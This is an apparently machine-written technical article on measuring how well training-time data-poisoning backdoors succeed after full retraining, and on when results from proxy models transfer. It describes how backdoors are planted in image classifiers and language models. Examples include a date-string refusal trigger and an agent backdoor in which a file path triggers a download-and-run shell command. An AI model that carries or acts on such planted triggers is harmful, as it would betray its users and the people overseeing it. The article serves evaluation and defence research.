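# Measuring the attack success rate of training-time backdoors after full retraining, and when results from proxy models transfer

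## Backdoors, victim models and proxy models

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when the input contains a feature that an attacker chose in advance. In a training-time backdoor, the attacker plants this behaviour by tampering with data that someone else, the victim, uses to train a model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) calls this data poisoning and distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also runs the training and hands over a finished model. Unlike an attacker who runs the training, one who only supplies data has to guess how the victim will train the model, and so does anyone estimating the attack's strength without repeating the victim's training.

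Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to recognise dogs correctly, but to label a dog "cat" when the picture contains a small coloured patch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and plants such backdoors in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The patch measures 8 by 8 pixels.

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a backdoor in a language model. The attacker slips a few examples into a chat model's fine-tuning data. Each adds the words "Current year: 2024" to an ordinary instruction and gives the same one-line refusal as the answer. After fine-tuning, the model refuses any prompt that contains the phrase and answers everything else normally.

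The patch and the date string are triggers, and "cat" and the refusal are target behaviours. A trigger can look ordinary. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses any file path containing "anthropic" as the trigger, and the target behaviour is a shell command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The attack success rate (ASR) is, roughly, the share of triggered test inputs on which the trained model shows the target behaviour.

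The poison set is all the altered or added training examples taken together. Write $C$ for the clean data, $\tau$ for the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target behaviour. In the simplest case, as Muhamed and colleagues set it out, the poison set is

$$S = \{(\tau(x_i), y_{\text{tgt}})\}_{i=1}^{k}$$

and the victim trains on $C \cup S$ in place of $C$.

A report needs to give the poison budget both as a count, $k$, and as a share of the training data. On CIFAR-10, 500 images are 1% of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added 250 poisoned documents to the training data of language models of different sizes. These documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which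 trained on far more text, but the attack worked about equally well on both. The percentages alone would make these look like very different attacks. A count also needs a unit. The lowest budget in Hu and colleagues' experiments was 2,500 documents, ten times as many, but these contained about 500,000 tokens (0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus), against about 420,000 for Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents.

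### Explicit poison and crafted poison

Explicit poison openly pairs the trigger with the target behaviour. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a simple example, which adds a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the corner of some training images and changes their labels to the target class. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, a poisoned document contains the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish, and the model learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. Explicit poison can also describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. Hu and colleagues wrote documents, such as a note on a software change, that mention in passing that a certain path sets off a certain command.

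Crafted poison works by another route. In *Sleeper Agent* the poisoned images are, say, photographs of cats with the correct label "cat". No patch appears on them. The attacker has shifted each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, and has chosen the shifts so that training on these cats moves the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on patched dogs labelled "cat" would. The quantity to minimise is

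$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

where $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient (the direction of change in the weights $\theta$) that comes from the poisoned images, and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient that would come from the attacker's real goal. Both are gradients of a particular network at particular weights, and the attacker has to use a network of their own to compute them.

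Crafted poison also exists for text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier et al., 2025) made language models learn a secret answer to a secret prompt when neither occurred in the training corpus. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of that corpus. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk et al., 2026) edits existing training documents using influence functions, which estimate how a change to one training example would change the finished model. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, editing 0.2% of the training data could compete with inserting explicit poison.

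Explicit and crafted poison transfer differently. Explicit poison pairs the trigger with the target output in the data itself, so any model that learns the data well can pick it up. Crafted poison depends on how one network's weights respond to it, and a different network, or the same one trained differently, may respond differently. Rosser and colleagues report transfer across architectures, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which reviews that work, says its reliable effects are limited to vision and fade under longer training. A good transfer result for explicit poison, such as stamped squares, is therefore weak evidence that crafted poison, such as gradient-matched cat images, will also transfer.

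Some attacks show the trigger openly in the training data but are still fitted to a model. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compares several attacks on a common benchmark, including the clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker optimises a perturbation of each image and then stamps a patch on top. Muhamed and colleagues use examples that each show the trigger, but they search for the combination that works best on a given model. Across their three main tasks, sets of equal size from the same pool gave success rates from 3% to 80%.

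### Training, and four things called retraining

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training begins from some initial weights, random ones if the network is new, and then repeats a single step thousands of times: take a batch of examples, compute the loss (how wrong the outputs are), and move the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the step is

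$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. It usually shrinks as training goes on, according to a schedule. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and training has converged when further steps hardly change the loss. The training seed fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models for 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, in batches of 128 images. They start with a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Hu and colleagues pretrain their language models (the long first stage, on general text) for one epoch of about 122,000 steps, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$. An image model therefore trains on each poisoned image 200 times, while a language model trains on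 each poisoned web document only once.

An evaluator who has a poison set in hand must train something on it, and the literature calls at least four different procedures "retraining".

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from random weights for their main experiment. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights).

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a new, usually much smaller dataset. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, mostly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

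In last-layer training, the evaluator freezes every layer of the network except the last. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of numbers, and only the last layer, a simple classifier, learns from the poisoned data.

The fourth procedure resumes a training run from a saved checkpoint. To avoid full pretraining, Souly and colleagues ran some of their tests by resuming Pythia, an open language model with published checkpoints, from halfway through its training and continuing for 100 steps with poison mixed in. Older image research used a similar procedure under the name "transfer learning". Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that one well-known test took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on the same images plus the poison, so the attacker could tamper with the data only in those last epochs.

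An attack's measured success can depend heavily on how the victim is trained. The hidden-trigger backdoor, an earlier crafted attack, succeeded 69% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced its original test, which trains only the last layer of the network used to craft the poison. When Souri and colleagues trained new networks from random weights on images poisoned by the same attack, its success rate averaged about 4%. The two tests also used different networks and numbers of poisoned images, so the training procedure may not explain the whole gap.

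Full retraining means training the model as the victim would, from the victim's normal starting point, on the whole poisoned dataset, with the standard learning rates, and for the full schedule. The exact procedure therefore depends on the victim.

| What the victim normally does | Full retraining | A cheaper stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Trains an image classifier from nothing | Random weights, all the data, the complete schedule | A few more epochs on a network already trained on the same images |
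| Fine-tunes a downloaded language model | The same downloaded weights, all the fine-tuning data, the complete schedule | Fewer clean examples and fewer epochs |
| Fits a classifier on top of a frozen network | The last layer only, on all the poisoned data | The same on a subset |
| Pretrains a language model and turns it into an assistant or agent | Random weights, the whole corpus, then every post-training stage | A hundred steps from a halfway checkpoint |

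Whether fine-tuning counts as full retraining thus depends on the victim. A short run from a late checkpoint is partial retraining for nearly every victim. It is full retraining only if the victim would also continue training from someone else's checkpoint, and the run lasts as long as the victim's would.

### Proxy models and diagnostic models

The victim model is the one whose vulnerability the evaluator wants to determine. A proxy model is a model or training run that takes less compute and that the evaluator uses to predict what the victim model will do. It gives the same kind of result as the victim, because the evaluator trains it on the poisoned data, shows it triggered inputs and counts successful attacks.

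A diagnostic model only inspects or scores the poison. Muhamed and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small text model, to read a poison set and predict how strong it would be. They also tested older methods that use gradients at a reference checkpoint to score each example. Neither approach imitates the victim's training or yields an attack success rate. Papers often call the network on which an attacker crafts poison the surrogate. It starts out as a diagnostic model that supplies gradients, and becomes a proxy when someone quotes the success rate measured on it as the strength of the attack.

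People accept proxies because every direct measurement requires a training run. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 H200s, high-end Nvidia processors, to pretrain one model of 4 billion parameters. Their main comparison covers three sizes, two triggers, two ways of writing the poison and three seeds, which makes 36 pretraining runs. From their figures, the pretraining alone adds up to about 1,430 processor-days, or nearly four years on a single H200. At lower poison budgets, they had enough compute for only one seed. Fine-tuning runs take far less compute, but an evaluator may want very many of them, because there are about $10^{21}$ ways to pick 9 poisoned examples out of 900, and training on a given choice is the only way to measure how strong it is.

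Ordinary model development has the same problem. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies choose their pretraining data by training small models on each candidate dataset, since a full-scale run for each would cost too much. Those proxies have to rank whole datasets correctly by average loss. A proxy for a backdoor has to predict a behaviour that may depend on a few hundred examples, so success at ranking datasets is weak evidence that a proxy can predict a backdoor.

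A proxy can differ from the victim in its:

- Starting weights. The proxy may begin from a half-trained checkpoint when the victim begins from random weights. For crafted poison a fresh random draw is already a difference, because the attacker fitted the poison to other weights.
- Architecture. Souri and colleagues craft poison on ResNet-18, a common image network, and try it on VGG11 and MobileNet-V2, which have a different internal layout.
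- Size. The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters, and they note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger.
- Optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. For reproducibility, Muhamed and colleagues compute most of their steps on the entire dataset at once, where ordinary training uses a random batch.
- Learning rate. Wang and colleagues train proxies at rates as low as $10^{-6}$, when $3 \times 10^{-4}$ is common for models of that size.
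- Training length. In *Sleeper Agent* the surrogate trains on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs and the victim for 80.
- Clean data. The small version of Muhamed and colleagues' refusal test has 200 clean examples around the poison, and the full version has 900.
- Later training stages. A language model fresh from pretraining has had no supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, and the victim's finished model may have gone through all three.

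Low-compute runs usually differ in several of these ways at once. The small refusal test also runs for half as many epochs as the full test, and its poison set has four examples instead of nine.

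## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is one count divided by another, and evaluators have to make choices about both. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the test inputs and $f_\theta$ the trained model, with $\tau$ adding the trigger as before. Let $J$ be the judge: a rule, a program or a person that looks at an output and returns 1 if it shows the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

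$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f_\theta(\tau(x_i))\big)$$

For an image classifier, $J$ only has to check whether the model's top class is the attacker's class. Judging a language model's output is harder, because the same behaviour can be worded in many ways and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Which inputs to test

The test inputs should be held out from both the clean training data and the poison set. Otherwise a high success rate may only show that the model memorised its poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues wrote roughly 1,000 test prompts per trigger, on topics and in styles that the poison did not use. For the file-path trigger, they also used 982 paths that appear in no poisoned document. After supervised fine-tuning, their largest model ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from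 the poison, so it had learned the general pattern.

The attack success rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Suppose the target is "cat" and an evaluator patches the whole CIFAR-10 test set, a tenth of which is cats. A model that ignores the patch and recognises 92% of cats would score 9.2% from the cats alone. On a two-class task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the same mistake could produce a rate near 50% without a backdoor. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, avoids this by counting only test texts whose true label is not the target.

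Evaluators also have to choose which non-target classes to include. Souri and colleagues build each attack for one source class and patch only images from that class. Averaging over all nine non-target classes would also be valid, but it would mostly measure whether a patch works on classes it wasn't built for, such as whether a patch meant for dogs works on trucks.

### Wrong answers that are not the attacker's

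In Souri and colleagues' main ResNet-18 experiment, the poisoned network correctly classifies 91.50% of source-class images without the patch and 12.96% with it. It puts 85.27% of the patched images in the attacker's class, and only these count towards the ASR. The remaining 1.77% land in the other eight classes. An evaluator who counted every error as a success would report 87.04%, and one who used the fall in accuracy would report 78.54%.

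The gap matters more for weak attacks. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, the network still classifies 61.04% of patched images correctly and 24.71% as the attacker's class. The other 14.25% go to other classes and make up more than a third of all the errors. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, therefore also reports "robust accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to at most 1, and any remainder is the share of triggered inputs assigned to neither the correct class nor the attacker's.

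### What a clean model does with the same inputs

Some triggered inputs would produce the target behaviour without any poisoning. Any network mistakes a few dogs for cats, and an 8-by-8 patch covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image, which may cause further mistakes. To measure the poison's contribution, an evaluator has to train the same model in the same way on unpoisoned data and test it on the same triggered inputs. Souri and colleagues say that their clean model's success rate is almost zero but don't give a figure. If so, nearly all of the 85.27% success rate is due to the poison.

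For other triggers the baseline can be enormous. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained pairs of text classifiers, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and gave both the same triggered test set. Some triggers were rare words. Others were a sentence structure or a style, so that adding the trigger meant rewriting the whole text, for instance in the manner of the Bible. Their results for BERT, a widely used text model, include these:

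| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 points |
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |

All four attacks look strong if only the poisoned models are tested. Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the high success rates on clean models. Rewriting produces odd text unlike anything in the training data, which a clean model misclassifies anyway, and it sometimes changes the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

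The proposed attack success rate difference (ASRD) is the absolute difference between the poisoned and clean models' attack success rates. Correcting for the clean model's rate is necessary, but the difference alone can mislead. When the clean model already scores 88.55%, poisoning can raise the rate by at most 11.45 points, however well the model has learned the trigger. The absolute value also hides whether poisoning raised or lowered the rate. Reporting both rates is safer.

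Comparing against a clean model matters most when the target behaviour is already common. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how often a language model prefers one entity to another after someone has planted favourable public comments in its training data. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, a 65-million-parameter model preferred the promoted entity 73.9% of the time. A clean model of the same size did so 55.3% of the time, so the poison accounts for 18.6 percentage points.

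### Recognising the target behaviour in text

The strictest rule for text requires an exact string. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning instruction-tuned models, uses a target of this kind, such as the word "Guatemala", in one setting. In another, the target is a category, such as any country in Central America, and an output counts as a success if it contains a member of the category from a word list. Under this second rule, the attack still counts as successful when the model has learned the category and names a different country each time.

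An attack on an agent should count as successful if the agent's output would do the intended damage. Hu and colleagues count an output if it contains the attacker's download-and-run command, with any optional settings, but not if it only mentions the script's address. They then had a language model check samples of the counted outputs. It rated 98.5% of the commands as executable for the file-path trigger and 93.7% for the other trigger, a string of rare characters. These checks covered only outputs the rule had accepted, so they can't reveal harmful commands that the rule missed because the backdoored model wrote them another way.

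An exact-string rule can miss many successful attacks, as an independent re-scoring of backdoor-removal experiments shows. The experimenters tried to edit a backdoor out of finished models. The backdoor was much like the one in Muhamed and colleagues' example, with one fixed refusal as the target behaviour. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, disabling 32 attention heads (small components that move information between words) lowered the exact-string ASR to about 65%. But 58 of the 256 outputs were variations on "We are sorry", which the rule did not count. When a judge model counted refusals in any wording, the rate was about 99%. A second technique seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor from the same model, but only 46% when measured by how far the model had returned to giving good answers.

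The re-scoring concerned backdoor removal, where undercounting successful attacks makes the defence look more effective than it is. The same undercount would make the attack look too weak in a test of whether poisoning works. The undercount may often be small, since the exact-string rule gave attack success rates over 99% on both models in the study before any editing. It became a problem once the editing had disturbed the learned refusal. A proxy model that has only partly learned a behaviour might also produce responses that narrowly miss the exact string, though the re-scoring did not test this.

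Judge models solve the wording problem and bring errors of their own. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

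The formula comes from work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but it also holds for backdoors. In one example from that work, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors on the first system are mostly failed attacks counted as successes, while on the second they are mostly successes counted as failures.

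False positives distort the measured rate most when the attack is weak. If the true rate is 1%, and a judge recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures, the measured rate is about 2.9% and most of the counted successes are mistakes. An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $\alpha$. Estimating those rates requires checking a sample of outputs by hand for the proxy and for the victim separately, since a small model's clumsy text may cause judging errors that a large model's text doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that accepted responses consisting only of end-of-text markers.

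### One attempt or many

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. An evaluator can draw one output per prompt or many. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single output. Pass@$k$ is the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ outputs succeeds. If $p_i$ is the chance of success in one attempt at prompt $i$, and the attempts are independent, the expected value is

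$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success on every prompt, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%. The same model therefore has an ASR of 2% if the evaluator reports the success rate per attempt, or about 48% if the evaluator counts a prompt as a success when any of its 32 attempts succeeds.

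Real prompts vary in how vulnerable they are. For the rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues' largest finished agent had a Pass@1 of 1.8% and a Pass@32 of 10.5%. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, Pass@32 would have been about 44%. Instead, the attack only ever worked on roughly one prompt in ten, and on those it worked about 17% of the time. Pass@1 alone does not determine Pass@32. A Pass@1 of 1.8% is compatible with a Pass@32 anywhere from 1.8% (if the attack always works on a few prompts and never on the rest) to about 44% (if all prompts are equally vulnerable).

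The choice between pass@1 and pass@$k$ depends on the attacker's situation. Pass@1 measures how likely the attack is to succeed on a single encounter with the trigger, and it's the right figure if a failed attempt would give the attacker away. Pass@$k$ fits an attacker who can repeat the same request without penalty until it works.

Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This argument supports counting many attempts, but it doesn't quite fit Pass@32, which repeats the same prompt, while many users would send different ones. If 32 users each send a different prompt, drawn at random, to a model with a Pass@1 of 1.8%, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.982^{32}$, which is the 44% again. In that scenario, the calculation should start from Pass@1, and Pass@32 understates the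 attacker's chance of success.

Pass@32 is better than Pass@1 at detecting weak backdoors. With the rare string, Hu and colleagues' smallest finished agent scored 0.1% on Pass@1 and 2.1% on Pass@32, which is much easier to tell from zero.

Attack success rates should be compared at the same $k$, the number of attempts allowed per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 attempts per prompt and its rival scored 31% with one. With 392 attempts, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

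The sampling temperature has to match too. In the same authors' tests on Llama 2 chat models, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts climbed. Raising the temperature gave many prompts a small chance of success where they had practically none, and lowered the chance for others. These changes barely affect the average, but the small chances add up over 49 attempts. A clean-model baseline should use the same temperature and number of attempts, because even with no jailbreak, 50 attempts at a very high temperature drew at least one compliant answer to 83% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts.

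### Probabilities that rise while outputs stay the same

An evaluator can measure how probable the target behaviour has become instead of counting outputs, and this may completely change whether an attack counts as successful. Rosser and colleagues ran 2,000 experiments on CIFAR-10, each meant to make a network misclassify a particular image after brief retraining. The attacks used no trigger, but the measurement problem is the same. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average, but the target was the network's top class in only 37% of cases, up from 10% before the attack.

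The 37% is somewhat high because the experiments paired each of 200 images with all ten classes as targets, so one target in ten was the class that the network already preferred. Without those 200 cases, the attack changed the top class in 547 of 1,800, or 30%. The same experiments therefore give a success rate of 100%, 37% or 30%, depending on how success is counted. In the follow-up on a small language model, the attack usually made the target word more probable, but that word overtook the correct one at only about 0.1% of positions.

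A backdoor can raise the target class's probability from 5% to 30% without changing the prediction, if another class is at 55%. A rise in probability is even less likely to show up in the output when the target is a long string, because the model has to get every token right. If the target has 20 tokens and the model, sampled at temperature 1, gives each correct token a probability of 70%, the whole string appears about 0.08% of the time. At 90% per token it appears 12% of the time, and at 99% it appears 82% of the time. As the per-token probability rises, the loss on triggered inputs falls steadily, while the exact-string ASR stays near zero for most of the range and then rises sharply.

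That steadiness makes a continuous measure useful for comparing poison sets or checkpoints on a proxy so weak that nearly every ASR is zero. The measure shows that the poison is pushing the model in the intended direction, but not that the push would be enough to change what the victim does, so it shouldn't be called attack success rate.

Some target behaviours are matters of degree. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the target is gibberish, and they measure it by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict. They sampled continuations of 300 held-out text openings with and without the trigger and averaged the increase in perplexity. Based on the outputs they looked at, they judged that an increase above 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or more poisoned documents, every model ended above 200, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. It would matter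 much more for a result near 50, where it would also help to know the share of outputs that are gibberish, since a few extreme outputs can raise the average.

### What else to measure on the same model

If the attacker's target class is "cat", a model that labels every input "cat" has an ASR of 100% even though it has no backdoor. Evaluators therefore also report clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Souri and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 92.31% when trained on clean data and 92.16% when trained on poisoned data. Its accuracy on the source class fell more, from 92.36% to 91.50%, though still within the error bars. Source-class accuracy is the better check because a drop confined to one of ten classes has little effect on the overall average.

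The false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the poisoned model shows the target behaviour. Clean accuracy gives only an upper bound on it. If the network recognises 91.50% of dogs without the patch, it classifies at most 8.50% of them as cats. For language models, the two terms overlap. Souly and colleagues test a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and they define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. This equals 1 minus the false-trigger rate and doesn't measure the quality of the English.

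The number of attempts also matters here. Hu and colleagues found the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of single outputs on trigger-free versions of their rare-string tasks. If those outputs were spread evenly over prompts, 32 attempts would produce the command at least once on about 1.9% of prompts. That is negligible next to a Pass@32 of 92.7% but larger than the 1.4% they report for their lowest poison budget. A result that small should be checked against a control without the trigger. They ran this control on the same model and tasks and got 0%.

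Random clean inputs are a lenient test because they rarely contain anything like the trigger. A model that had learned to misbehave at any strange string could still have a perfect ASR and false-trigger rate. Souly and colleagues check for this by measuring near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a string that resembles the trigger but differs from it. In their language-switching tests, near-trigger accuracy stayed high in the models they checked, so those models had learned the particular trigger. When the trigger is a family of strings, such as any path containing "anthropic", the evaluator has to decide beforehand which variants belong to it, because that determines whether an output counts as a success or a false alarm.

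## Training the victim model in full

An attack success rate describes one trained model, so the evaluator first has to produce that model. When the victim trains an image classifier from nothing, full retraining goes in this order:

1. Fix the poison. Save the exact poisoned files with their labels, as well as the trigger for the test, and leave both alone from then on.
2. Draw fresh random weights, even if the attacker's own network is available as a starting point.
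3. Train on the whole poisoned dataset with the victim's usual optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation. Augmentation alters each image at random every time it comes up, usually by cropping it or flipping it left to right.
4. Check that clean accuracy is normal, by comparison with a model trained in the same way on unpoisoned data.
5. Measure the attack success rate on held-out triggered inputs.

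Keeping the same poisoned images across reruns matters most when the poisoning rate is low. Wu and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which training images to poison. At a 10% poisoning rate, most of the rules gave similar attack success rates, but at 1% the choice of rule affected the success rate. An evaluator who picks new images for a rerun is therefore testing a different poison set. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, who keep a public leaderboard of attacks, require entrants to post their poisoned images online so that others can retrain on the same files.

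The test trigger needs the same care, because it can differ from the trigger in the training images. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. In one, Narcissus, the trigger changes CIFAR-10 pixels by up to 16 steps out of 255 in training and by up to 48 at test time. An evaluator who tested with the training version would be measuring a different attack.

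Training on a subset saves compute but can greatly change the measured success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. The clean-label backdoor succeeded about 4% of the time with 10,000 images and 92% of the time with all 50,000. Over the same increase, the success rate of convex polytope, an attack without a trigger, fell from 82% to 26%.

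The run also has to include the victim's last stage of training. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, trained networks on poisoned data and then fine-tuned them on a smaller clean set, as a company with trusted in-house data might. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by a faint wave pattern had a success rate of 90% on ResNet-50 before the fine-tuning and 6% after it, so 6% is the relevant figure for a victim who always finishes with clean data.

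### Telling whether the run has finished

A training run is finished when it has completed its whole schedule and its loss, clean accuracy and attack success rate have all levelled off. A plateau before the last scheduled cut in the learning rate doesn't count, because the loss often drops again right after a cut.

Training accuracy is a useful check on whether a victim model is fully trained, but it is not sufficient. Schwarzschild and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified practically all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly after 200 epochs, with or without augmentation. On test images it reached 94.96% with augmentation and normalisation (rescaling the pixel values) and 87.05% without them. Both runs had converged, but only the run with augmentation and normalisation produced a classifier that a competent victim would deploy. A fixed number of epochs also does not guarantee convergence.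 A smaller network, a variant of AlexNet, still got almost 10% of its training images wrong after 200 epochs with augmentation and the Adam optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the more usual choice for such networks, it got about 1% wrong.

The attack success rate should be plotted throughout training, separately from clean accuracy, because networks learn poisoned and clean images at different speeds. Wu and colleagues tracked the loss on each group. In most cases it fell much faster on the poisoned images, so stopping early would produce a classifier with a strong backdoor but poor accuracy on its ordinary task. The exception was BadNets, a classic attack that stamps a small patch on training images and changes their labels. Its loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, so stopping early would have understated the strength of a backdoor that worked well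 by the end of training.

Low clean accuracy makes a failed attack hard to interpret. For the first version of their benchmark, in 2022, Wu and colleagues trained every victim model from scratch without data augmentation. EfficientNet-B3, an image network that normally does well, reached only 64.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. BadNets and three other attacks failed to plant a backdoor in it, even with 5% of the training set poisoned. PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% and was easy to backdoor. The attacks may have failed on EfficientNet-B3 because it resists them or because it learned too little in general, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

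A less accurate classifier can be easier to attack. Truong and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy had failed to improve for five epochs, which for ResNet-50 happened after about 15 epochs on average. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 69% to 74% clean accuracy, compared with 92% or 93% for NasNet. But the wave pattern had an attack success rate of 90% on ResNet-50 and only 63% on NasNet. An evaluator therefore can't assume that under-training shifts the attack success rate in a particular direction.

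Filtering the test set can reduce the influence of ordinary errors. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts an attack only on inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. Each model is then tested on a different set of inputs, so a report that uses this filter should also include the number of inputs that passed it.

### The benchmark of 2021

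Until about 2020, researchers mostly tested each new poisoning attack under conditions they chose themselves. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated those conditions, then tested the same attacks on a common benchmark, which they presented in 2021. Two of the attacks were backdoors, and both used crafted poison.

| | Clean-label backdoor, original test | Hidden-trigger backdoor, original test | Both, from-scratch benchmark |
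|---|---|---|---|
| Victim network | A narrow ResNet | A modified AlexNet | ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 |
| What the victim trains | All weights, from random values | Last layer only, for 20 epochs | All weights, from random values, for 200 epochs |
| Poisoned images | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| Largest pixel change | 16/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Patch, in pixels | 3 × 3 | 8 × 8 | 5 × 5 |
| Augmentation | None | None | Crops and flips, also on poisoned images |
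| Success rate | 86% | 69% | 1.00% (clean-label), 2.67% (hidden-trigger) |

The published average of 2.67% seems to be wrong, since the scores on the three networks were 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.67%. Either way, both backdoors practically disappeared.

The table doesn't support the conclusion that full retraining destroys crafted poison. The clean-label backdoor had already reached 86% success on a network trained from random weights, so its fall to 1% must have other causes. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the switch from last-layer to full training coincided with a different network, fewer poisoned images, smaller pixel changes, a smaller patch and augmentation.

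One crafted attack, Witches' Brew, did much better under the same conditions. It has no trigger and is designed to make the victim misclassify one particular, unaltered test image. It succeeded 26% of the time on average, with rates of 45% on ResNet-18 (the type of network the attacker had access to), 25% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. Its poison is crafted by matching gradients, a method that Souri and colleagues later adapted for backdoors in *Sleeper Agent*.

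The results on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, also count against a general rule. The victim trained a VGG16 network from scratch on data that included 250 poisoned images. Both backdoors had a 0% success rate and Witches' Brew succeeded 32% of the time, but Bullseye Polytope, a triggerless attack that had succeeded only 2.33% of the time on CIFAR-10, reached 44%. Each Tiny ImageNet figure is rough because it comes from 25 trials.

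### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues also reran the original tests, changing one condition at a time. These experiments are better evidence of the causes than the benchmark scores are.

| Change to the original test | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Normalisation and augmentation | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 in place of the original network | 80% | 18% |
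| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 10% | 59% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 97% | 33% |
| Victim architecture that the attacker did not use | 86% (already so in the original) | 2% |

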